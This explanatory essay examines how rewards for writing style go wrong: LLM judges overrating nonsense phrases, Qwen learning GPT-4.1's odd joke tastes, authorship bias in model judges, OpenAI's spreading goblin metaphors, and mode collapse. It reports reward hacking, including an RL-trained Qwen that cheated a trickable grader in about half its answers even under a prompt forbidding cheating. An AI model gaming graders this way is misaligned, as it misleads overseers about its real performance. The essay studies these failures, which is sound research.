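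Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who had no part in the research, agreed that such phrases can bypass a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different. He thinks nearly every form of intelligence has blind spots. Asking people to rate the same versions would show whether they share this one. Even if they do, an automatic judge is easier to exploit, because a model being trained to write can try thousands of phrases on it with nobody reading the results. Heilig warns that models that judge one another's work could pass on a preference for these phrases to later versions.

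### Why striking phrases stop working

The blogger nostalgebraist criticised a milder form of this style in *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2025), an essay on fiction by DeepSeek's R1 and by an OpenAI model trained for creative writing. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and nostalgebraist uses Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a phrase that startles by joining things that don't normally go together. In one of R1's stories, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. Unlike Heilig's test phrases, this makes some sense, since the laughter belongs to a remembered summer. But the models use too many such phrases, one after another.

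A striking image stands out when the sentences around it are plainer. The reader also has to stop and work out what it means, which is worth doing if the story then uses the image. When every sentence has such an image, none stands out, and the reader has to interpret a new one before the story has used the last.

Suppose each image adds 3 points to a story, but every pair of images costs 1 point because they compete for attention. With n images, the story gains

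value = 3n − n(n − 1)/2

One image is worth 3 points, two are worth 5, and three or four are worth 6. After that the value falls, reaching 0 at seven images and −15 at ten. A judge trained only on stories with zero, one or two images, worth 0, 3 and 5 points, could reasonably learn that each image adds about 2.5 points. It would then give ten images a score of about 25. Reinforcement learning would push the writer towards stories with many images, which the judge overrates most.

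Repetition across stories has a similar effect. A reader new to R1 may admire the jar of laughter, but after ten of its stories that reader expects an abstract noun to spill, pool or unspool and, in Schmidhuber's terms, has nothing left to learn from the next one. Raters who compare two stories at a time may never read enough of them to notice the pattern, so their choices provide little evidence of how tiresome the device becomes.

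### The funniest joke according to GPT-4.1

In *Generating the funniest joke with RL (according to GPT-4.1)* (2025), the blogger agg used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-8B to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 scoring them. In this small experiment, Qwen learned GPT-4.1's odd tastes.

At first GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. The blogger then wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. The scores rose steadily, and Qwen learned to write absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. A bonus joke about a tiny alien spaceship helped one joke score 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality.

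Agg decided that originality had too much weight and asked GPT-4.1 to rate only how funny the jokes were, taking originality into account. The scores rose again, and Qwen began to write about people being scammed by the devil. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint produced a different winning joke. It begins with a cat and a laser pointer, moves on to wizardry, a portal to a Realm of Snacks and mice forming a union, and ends with a LinkedIn message sent by accident. Agg had never asked for absurd jokes, and concluded that Qwen had simply learned what GPT-4.1 rates highly.

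The comments below the post suggest that the judge's instructions matter too. One reader asked Claude 3.7 to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10. The reader then told Claude that it would see many jokes, some good and some bad, and asked it to be completely honest. This time it gave 3 out of 10 and accurately described the joke as disjointed. Another reader tried something similar and got a score of 7, though the response also described the joke as disjointed. These are single attempts, and a model's scores vary from one attempt to the next, so they don't show how large the effect is.

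Training in the opposite direction was no more successful. One run rewarded the least funny joke, with o4-mini as judge. The winning joke, which scored 10 out of 10 for unfunniness, was a question about why a coffee bean failed at prom, answered with a long string of meaningless characters. The judge could identify this nonsense as a failed joke, whereas the cat's adventures had enough of the vocabulary and structure of whimsical humour to score well.

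### Sibley on taste and rules

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to expect this kind of failure. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a vase is pale blue or that a poem has fourteen lines. Seeing that the vase is delicate or the poem graceful also takes what Sibley calls taste or sensitivity. He calls words such as "delicate", "graceful" and "garish" aesthetic terms, and argues that no list of non-aesthetic features can guarantee that one of these terms applies.

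Sibley compares aesthetic terms with other words. A shape is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles, so anyone who knows these facts can conclude that it is square without looking. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but some abilities, such as grasping new facts quickly, always count towards it, and a person with enough of them must be intelligent. Sibley thinks aesthetic terms don't work even in this looser way. Pale colours and thin, curving lines often make a picture delicate, but another picture that fits the same description may be insipid.

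Sibley accepts that features can rule out an aesthetic term. A picture painted entirely in pale pastels can't be garish, for example. He also accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, so a critic can truthfully say that a drawing is graceful because of the sweep of one line. The remark helps other people see the grace in the drawing, but nobody could deduce the grace from the remark alone.

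If Sibley is right, something can always have every non-aesthetic feature that a reward measures and still lack the intended aesthetic quality. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such things, as the pointless checks in DeepMind's chess puzzles showed. A formula that counted unusual pairs of words would reward Heilig's whispering photons.

Rubrics for stories are more complicated, because many of their items are themselves aesthetic terms. Asking whether the dialogue is witty doesn't reduce wit to anything simpler, so Sibley would not object. But the grader still has to recognise wit, and agg's detailed rubric was only as good as GPT-4.1's ability to judge humour.

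### The same words with a different author

Sibley's argument concerns what is in the work, whereas experiments on authorship keep the work the same and change what the reader believes about it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (earlier titled *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*), Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles.

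Their 556 participants each saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. Some saw no information about authors, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels that attributed GPT-4's passages to Queneau. Thirteen language models did the same task. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages that the same 14 models had written. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written passage.

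| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, passages by GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, passages by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Both people and models were more likely to choose a passage when it was presented as written by a person. In the first study, the effect was larger in all 13 models than in people.

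The original labels might have exaggerated the effect, because they set a famous author against text "generated" by GPT-4. Haverals and Martin therefore retested the models using the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and then "an award-winning AI" and "a human". The effects were about as large as before. They didn't repeat these checks with people, so some of the 13.7-point effect in people could still be due to Queneau's name.

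The second study contains 5,846 cases in which the same model judged the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The model's choice changed in 32.5 percent of them. Some changes would happen by chance, since models don't always repeat their choices. But combining the 32.5 percent rate with the 25.8-point difference implies that the model chose whichever passage was labeled human in about 29 percent of cases, and whichever was labeled AI in only about 3 percent.

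The models' stated reasons also changed with the labels. For a story in Cockney dialect, Wright used phonetic spelling so heavy that readers almost have to say it aloud, while GPT-4 mostly added slang to ordinary English. When the labels were correct, models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials and praised Wright's spelling for its commitment to the accent. When the labels were swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 trials and called Wright's a caricature or almost incomprehensible. The same swap raised the share of people choosing GPT-4's version by 11.6 percentage points.

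When a model argued under both labels about whether a passage obeyed the rules of its style, the argument switched sides in 30 percent of cases. The figure was 13 percent for arguments about novelty and 9 percent for arguments about clarity. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may be rationalisations that did not influence the choice.

Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to treat human judgement as the standard, and that the training text often mentions AI writing alongside criticism. Comparing models before and after training on feedback would help to test this. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) found a similar bias with literary texts in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* also describes a study in which models generally trusted human authors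 more than AI ones and were strongly biased against Chinese authors.

### Walton's categories

Some of these changes are plainly mistakes. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses the letter, and GPT-4's version uses it nine times. Models still chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 trials when they believed a person had written it, up from 11 of 38 with correct labels. The number of e's doesn't depend on who typed them. (People moved the other way, from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33, though with groups this small the difference could be chance.)

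In other cases, background knowledge properly affects a judgement. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in *Categories of Art* (1970) that a work's aesthetic qualities depend on the category in which people perceive it, such as painting, sonata or sonnet. Relative to a category, a feature is standard if works normally have it, variable if works differ in it, and contra-standard if it tends to disqualify a work from the category. Flatness is standard for paintings, so viewers hardly notice it. Colours and shapes are variable, and give a painting most of its expressive character. A moving part would be contra-standard, so it would shock viewers.

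Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. They all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces are moulded like relief maps, some jagged and others gently rolling. This society would see Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica. People who know paintings find it violent and dynamic, because they take its flatness for granted and attend to its figures. Members of the imagined society would take the figures for granted and notice the flatness, so they might well find the same picture cold, lifeless or serene.

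Walton thinks some categories are correct for a work and others aren't, so some reactions to it are better than others. A category is more likely to be correct if the work has many of the category's standard features, if the work is better or more interesting when perceived that way, if the artist intended it, and if the artist's society recognised the category. The last two conditions depend on the work's history, which nobody can learn by examining the object alone.

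Queneau's science fiction exercise, for example, has a flying saucer, a Martian and alien words such as "vrxtz", while GPT-4's version moves the bus story onto a shuttle. Readers who take Queneau's passage as a comic exercise will enjoy the invented words, but those who expect a serious story about the future may find them silly. Authorship can legitimately matter here because Queneau's name is evidence of what the passage was meant to be. That doesn't justify a general preference for human authors, yet the models preferred passages labelled as human-written even when the labels named nobody.

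Nonsense verse shows how far standards can differ between genres. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers gave AI-written nonsense poems an average of 1.80 for making sense and AI-written modern poems 2.49. They also rated nonsense poems, whether by people or by AI, as less serious than modern ones. The poems differed, so this doesn't test Walton's claim directly. But a nonsense poem isn't worse for making little sense, so rewarding a model for making sense would spoil its nonsense verse.

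Walton's argument can also be used to partly defend GPT against Heilig. A model asked to rate the "literary quality" of a sentence about photons whispering prayers might treat it as surrealist poetry, which doesn't have to make literal sense. But surrealist poems can also be good or bad, and Heilig made his versions by mixing in words from set categories. If the model gave most of these mixtures high marks, it would be failing to distinguish good from bad even by the looser standards of surrealist poetry.

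### What a score of the text alone leaves out

If the quality of a text varies with its context, a reward that depends only on the text can't measure that quality accurately. Such a reward gives identical texts the same score, even if one appears in a parody and the other in a news report.

Suppose a sentence deserves 9 out of 10 in a parody and 3 in a news report, and both contexts are equally common. The best single score is 6, which is wrong by 3 points each time. More generally,

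lowest possible average squared error = average variance of a text's quality across its contexts

In the example, this is 9. More training examples would help the reward model estimate the average of 6 more precisely, but the error would stay at 9 because the model lacks the information it needs to do better.

Comparisons have the same problem. In the Cockney trials, models chose GPT-4's version 23 percent of the time with correct labels and 90 percent with swapped ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its score is 1.2 points below Wright's in the first case and 2.2 points above in the second. A reward model trained on an equal mixture of these choices, without the labels, would put GPT-4's version ahead by 0.26 points. That slight lead doesn't match the judgements under either set of labels, and training would favour GPT-4's version in every context.

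Leaving out the labels is an advantage here, because a style match shouldn't depend on who wrote the text. If the genre were left out instead, the same reward model would make the same kind of error, and the omission would be a disadvantage.

### Adding the context

The argument rules out rewards that depend only on the text, but a reward can also take the context as input, and many already do. The image reward models are given the user's prompt along with the picture, and the story judges are given the request. A judge can therefore give the same sentence a 9 when the request is for a parody and a 3 when it is for news. The context can also include the agent's earlier writing.

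Designers then have to decide which facts belong in the context. The experiments with labels show that a judge can misuse information as well as lack it. The University of Zurich's article recommends asking a model for its evaluation twice, once with the source and once without. If the evaluations differ, somebody still has to decide whether the source should matter. It shouldn't matter for a lipogram, but it should for a prison memoir, which readers value partly as testimony and would judge differently if the author had never been in prison.

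Some of the relevant context is hard to supply. Whether a reader will enjoy another jar of laughter depends on what that reader has already read, which a judge scoring one story doesn't know. Context is even harder to supply when a work belongs to a new category. Walton discusses Arnold Schoenberg's early twelve-tone music, which would sound chaotic if judged as traditional tonal music. Listeners could hear it properly only as twelve-tone music, but that category was not yet established when Schoenberg began to write it.

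A reward model trained on listeners' earlier choices would probably have scored it that way. This is a particular problem for transformational creativity, because past judgements are the worst guide to the most radical works. A designer could describe the new category to an LLM judge or show the judge some examples, but somebody has to recognise the category first.

### Learning without a rule

Sibley's argument doesn't rule out learning to judge grace from examples. He says that no general list of features guarantees grace, but also that grace depends on a work's ordinary features. If so, two drawings that match in every line, seen in the same context, must be equally graceful. In a fixed context, grace is therefore a function of the complete drawing, even if nobody can state that function as a rule. A neural network can estimate it from examples without being given the rule.

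People learn taste from examples too. Walton stresses that hearing a piece as a sonata takes experience with sonatas, not just a definition. Sibley allows that a person without taste might learn from past cases to guess fairly reliably which things others will call delicate. He wouldn't count this as seeing the delicacy, but a reward only has to identify which works have the quality.

On the Reddit stories, the reward model trained on full texts predicted readers' votes much better than the simple model with 32 features, and its designers didn't have to say what makes a story good. This is some evidence that a model can learn more from examples than from a list of features. A better list would narrow the gap, and some of what the reward model learned may reflect Reddit users' habits more than literary quality.

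A network trained this way is reliable only for works that resemble its examples, probably because the same feature can have different effects in different works. Pale colours, to use Sibley's example, can make most pictures in a collection more delicate but make an unusual one insipid. The network may learn to reward pale colours and miss the exception, especially if the collection contains few insipid pictures. If it does, a generator trained on its score will produce more and more insipid pictures.

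People can correct the errors they have noticed by labelling those new pictures and retraining the network, but the correction may be narrow. GPT's recognition of Heilig's published phrases shows that a model can learn to recognise a few examples of nonsense without learning to recognise nonsense in general.

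## OpenAI's goblin metaphors and a reward for playful style

A reward given in only one context can still change behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward given only for answers in a playful "Nerdy" style. The reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and ChatGPT began mentioning them in other styles too.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

ChatGPT users can choose a personality. Each personality has a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the Nerdy personality described a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension through playful language. The parts OpenAI has published don't mention goblins.

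OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time. Bogdanovici objects in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A 175 percent rise could take a word from 4 answers in a million to 11 in a million, or from 4 in a hundred to 11 in a hundred.

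Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, which Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* dates to March 2026. In the Hacker News forum post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported three goblins in four messages, including "legal goblins" and "the important goblin".

This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy style produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5 percent of responses produced the remaining 33.3 percent. The ratio between the two rates is

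(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average non-Nerdy response. Some of this gap could come from the prompt, or from the questions that people who choose a nerdy assistant tend to ask.

PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

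| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Mentions grew about 40-fold in the Nerdy style and 1.64-fold in the default style. If the ratio of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and the default style is representative of the others, the ratio under GPT-5.2 was only about 3. The prompt can't easily explain this increase unless OpenAI rewrote it between the two models.

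### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the model's habit of using goblin metaphors. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word.

Suppose a task has eight answers. The two that mention goblins score 0.8 and 0.7, and the other six average 0.6, so the goblin answers have an uplift of 0.15. Comparing answers within a task matters because some tasks, such as questions about fantasy games, produce more mentions of goblins and may also earn higher scores for unrelated reasons.

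The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. The company doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16 of them. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, the creature answers would score higher in 16 or more only about 1.3 percent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if OpenAI checked only this reward, but weaker if it checked dozens and picked the most striking.

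The audit also can't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the writing around them. An answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "problem", leaving the rest of the answer alone, and scoring it again, but it doesn't report doing so.

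### How the habit spread

The audit could explain goblins in Nerdy answers, but not in other answers. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases, although OpenAI applied the reward only with the prompt.

This is possible because the same network weights produce every answer. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts, unless something in the training prevents this. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through its training data:

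1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses answers like these for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

The fourth step can spread a habit beyond its original setting. If someone fine-tuned a model on a random sample of ChatGPT's responses, with the system prompts removed, only one response in forty would be Nerdy. But by OpenAI's figures, the sample would have 2.9 times as many goblin mentions per response as the non-Nerdy responses alone. The model would learn to mention goblins at that higher rate even without a system prompt. OpenAI doesn't say that it built its training data this way.

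OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were relevant to the context. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers.

OpenAI measured how much the reward favored the words, observed the two rates rising together, and confirmed that the words were in the data. It inferred that the reward caused the rise and that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other answers, writing that the evidence "suggests" this. Another change during training could have raised both rates. A direct test would train two copies of a model, identical except that only one received the Nerdy reward, and compare their answers without the prompt. A third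 copy, trained with the reward but on filtered data, would show how much the fine-tuning contributed. OpenAI reports no such experiment, which would be expensive with a model of this size.

The live figures also complicate the inference, because mentions rose far more in the Nerdy style than in the default one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, whereas they rose in nearly equal proportion during training. The two comparisons cover different periods and samples, so they don't contradict each other, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

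The reward also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from, because it can only reinforce words that the model already writes. A commenter on the post by pants2 pointed out that engineers already use "gremlins in the machine" as shorthand for hidden, unpredictable faults. A model trained on their writing could have picked up the metaphor before any reward favoured it.

### A controlled experiment with goblins

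In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the spread directly in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on answers containing the word "goblin" under a single system prompt, then tested it under other prompts. They repeated this with 15 different training prompts.

After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under other prompts, a gap of 16.6 points. When the training prompt instead described a playful mentor, which sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

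They attribute this to a default persona, the helpful assistant a model plays unless asked to play something else, which influences all its other personas. On this account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes behaviour everywhere, while training under a more distant prompt has a more local effect. To measure distance, they compared the network's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default. Across four trained behaviours, greater distance correlated with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

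On this evidence, training under the Nerdy prompt alone should have kept most goblin mentions in Nerdy answers. But an earlier round of training can remove this separation. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then continued training under more specific prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. ChatGPT's goblins may have spread in a similar way, since mentions had already risen with GPT-5.1 and reused answers could have taught the habit to the default persona.

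These models imitated answers that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward that only tended to favour it. Reinforcement learning may spread habits more widely than imitation does. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen on programming problems with a grader that it could trick. After training, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that forbade cheating.

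### Scoring one answer at a time

The spread explains why goblins appeared where nobody had asked for playfulness. The reward was also misspecified within the Nerdy style itself. As OpenAI says, a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, but it becomes tiresome with repetition, like the pooling laughter in R1's stories. A reward that scores each answer separately gives a goblin the same credit no matter how many other answers contain one.

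Let g be the share of answers that mention a goblin, and u the extra reward that a goblin earns. Then

average reward = average reward without goblins + u × g

This rises linearly with g, so the best policy puts a goblin in every answer, however small u is. Suppose a reader who receives 200 answers a month enjoys two goblins and is annoyed by any more. The best g for that reader is 1 percent. In practice, training stops long before g reaches 100 percent, but it pushes g up throughout.

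Each score could be accurate for the answer it rated, unlike the high marks that GPT gave to literary-sounding nonsense. A more accurate judge of single answers might still favour those with goblin metaphors, and so might a panel of expert readers who each rated one answer.

Unlike a columnist, who would probably avoid using a goblin metaphor two days in a row, a language model has no memory of its other training answers. The same policy also writes for everyone who uses ChatGPT, so all its readers encounter the same mannerism. The result resembles a mild form of mode collapse, in which the answers still differ in content but share a figure of speech.

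A reward for style would work better if it compared each answer with a sample of recent ones and gave less credit for a metaphor as it became common. The store of earlier puzzles helped in a similar way in DeepMind's chess project. As in novelty search, designers would still have to choose which features to compare, because an answer about tax law and one about gardening can differ in nearly every sentence and still use the same goblin metaphor.

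### The repairs and their critics

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI therefore added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The company also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

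Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality, but the drop is weak evidence of any change in the other styles. If Nerdy answers contained two thirds of the mentions, removing them would cut the total by about two thirds even if every other answer stayed the same.

PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid solution", and *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the fix as asking the model nicely. Both are right about GPT-5.5 in Codex, where the instruction suppresses a habit that remains in the weights. An instruction may not suppress it completely. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request, and a prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2 percent, compared with zero before the training. But both critics leave out that OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, which addresses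 the probable causes in later models.

Zhao and colleagues offer another way to limit the spread of a habit. While training Qwen under one prompt, they added a KL penalty for changing its answers under the default prompt. Qwen then mentioned goblins in 61.0 percent of answers under the training prompt but only 4.5 percent under others. The penalty might have limited goblin mentions in ChatGPT's other styles, though people using the Nerdy style would have seen as many as before.

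The LessWrong essay takes its title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal far beyond what its makers intended. The essay argues that goblins spread through shared weights and reused data, without the model planning it, so a narrow reward can affect behaviour elsewhere even in a system that isn't superintelligent. It accepts that Bostrom's catastrophe needs much more, including a machine that pursues its own goals and acquires resources.

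It also argues that OpenAI caught this habit because a text search can find a single odd noun. A search would not reveal that a model had become slightly too confident or framed ambiguous questions the same way every time. Even though "goblin" was easy to search for, users were complaining about GPT-5.4 several months after OpenAI first counted the word.

Bogdanovici expects that a model prevented from using goblin metaphors will develop another stylistic marker. Whether it does depends on what the reward favoured. If it favoured the creature words themselves, removing it and filtering the data should largely solve the problem. If it favoured playfulness, and goblins were an easy way to sound playful, a new reward for playfulness that scores one answer at a time could produce a different verbal habit, which the filter for creature words would miss.

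## Rewarding variety when outputs become alike

ChatGPT's goblins were a single mannerism repeated across many answers, but mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few similar ones, can affect the vocabulary, plots and ideas in everything a model writes. According to the online overview *Generative AI mode collapse*, the training that causes this loss of variety often improves the typical answer, and people can see the loss only by comparing many outputs.

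### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, made such a comparison with 1.13 million English poems. They took 15 forms, such as the haiku and the couplet, and 248 topics from the Poetry Foundation's collection, making 3,720 combinations. Nineteen language models each wrote a request for a poem for every combination, and 16 of them, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, answered all 70,680 requests. The varied wording of the requests made the poems less likely to resemble one another merely because of a shared prompt.

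To measure how alike two poems are, Matthews and Hamilton divided the number of content words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If each poem has 20 different content words and they share 5, the similarity is 5/35, or 0.14. They averaged this over pairs of poems by the same model in the same form and on the same topic. Haiku were the most alike, at 0.159, and couplets the least, at 0.082. Poems on the same topic should share some words, so these averages don't show how much similarity is too much.

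The counts of single words and phrases are more striking, because they cover all 248 topics.

| Word or opening phrase | Model | Share of its poems |
|---|---|---|
| "light" | Every model | More than 40% |
| "light" | Ministral 3 (3 billion parameters) | 65% |
| "quiet" | GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 66% |
| "plea" | Gemma 3 | 26% to 53%, depending on size |
| "plea" | All other models | 2% at most |
| Opens with "in twilight's hush" | Ministral 3 family | 16.8% |

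Some habits are specific to one family of models, like Gemma's "plea", while others appear in models from different developers. When asked for a haiku about prison, a model from the Allen Institute for AI began with "Cold stone walls confine" and one from Meta began with "Cold steel walls confine".

The models could produce a much wider range of rhymes than they usually did. Each used between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, but the most common 1 percent of pairs made up 31 to 50 percent of all uses. In 1,442 published poems by people, the figure was 12 percent. This probably exaggerates the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the top 1 percent's share tends to grow with the size of a collection. For example, if the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the top 1 percent of words account for 39 percent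 of uses in a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 62 percent in one of 100,000. Comparing the published poems with 1,442 poems from each model would be fairer.

Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because the models have large vocabularies but seldom use them. The pass@k dispute involved a similar gap, in which a model could produce a correct solution but rarely did. Matthews and Hamilton used only automatic counts and make no claim about whether the poems are good. They also tested only models that had finished training, so their results can't show how much of the sameness reinforcement learning caused.

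### Sameness across companies' models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in answers to 100 open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings of two answers with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

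Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. If different companies' models give similar answers, a user can't get much more variety by switching between them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity even if the ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, they found that 20 to 32 percent still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after accounting for shared topic and format. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers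 to the same requests would be.

They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. In data that Jiang's team shared from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2 percent of answers and weaving in 3.3 percent. In new answers from 15 more recent models, the river appeared in 80.5 percent, and the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. The example shows one dominant idea with many rare alternatives. It is also an extreme case, since time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety, which suggests that the models can still produce the alternatives.

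### Why maximising reward narrows output

Suppose a model can end a story in three ways, and the first ending earns slightly more reward than the others. Writing the second or third lowers its average reward, so the best policy is to write the first every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this mode collapse is optimal even if the reward measures quality perfectly and the model has explored every possibility. But someone who asks for ten stories doesn't want the best one ten times, and a reward that scores each story separately doesn't account for that. If several endings tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, including always writing the same one.

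A KL penalty changes the optimum by charging the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If b is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / b) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table applies this to the three endings.

| | First ending | Second ending | Third ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
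| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best probability, b = 1 | 52.5% | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| Best probability, b = 0.1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| Best probability, b = 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

At b = 0.1, the extra reward of 0.1 multiplies the first ending's odds by e, about 2.7, and at b = 0.02 by about 148. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that at 0.001, a commonly used strength, the same extra reward multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

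A gap of 0.1 may be just an error in the reward. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models and LLM judges agreed less with people on answers of similar quality. A judge might prefer one of two equally good endings, and training with a weak penalty would then almost eliminate the other.

The table also shows that the second and third endings stay in the ratio of 3 to 2 at every strength, because their rewards are equal. The penalty preserves the starting model's ratio of probabilities between answers with equal rewards, so it never makes a rare answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one. A model that starts out comparing time to a river fifteen times as often as to a glacier will keep doing so if both comparisons receive the same reward.

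In practice, training can narrow a model's output even when different correct solutions earn equal rewards. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A program checked each answer and identified which solution it was. A solution with a small early lead appears more often in the model's attempts, so training reinforces it more often and its lead grows. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model in 15 settings, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of them. Larger models showed the same concentration. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 colouring problems eight times each without a mistake, but 95 percent of the pairs of answers to the same problem had identical colourings.

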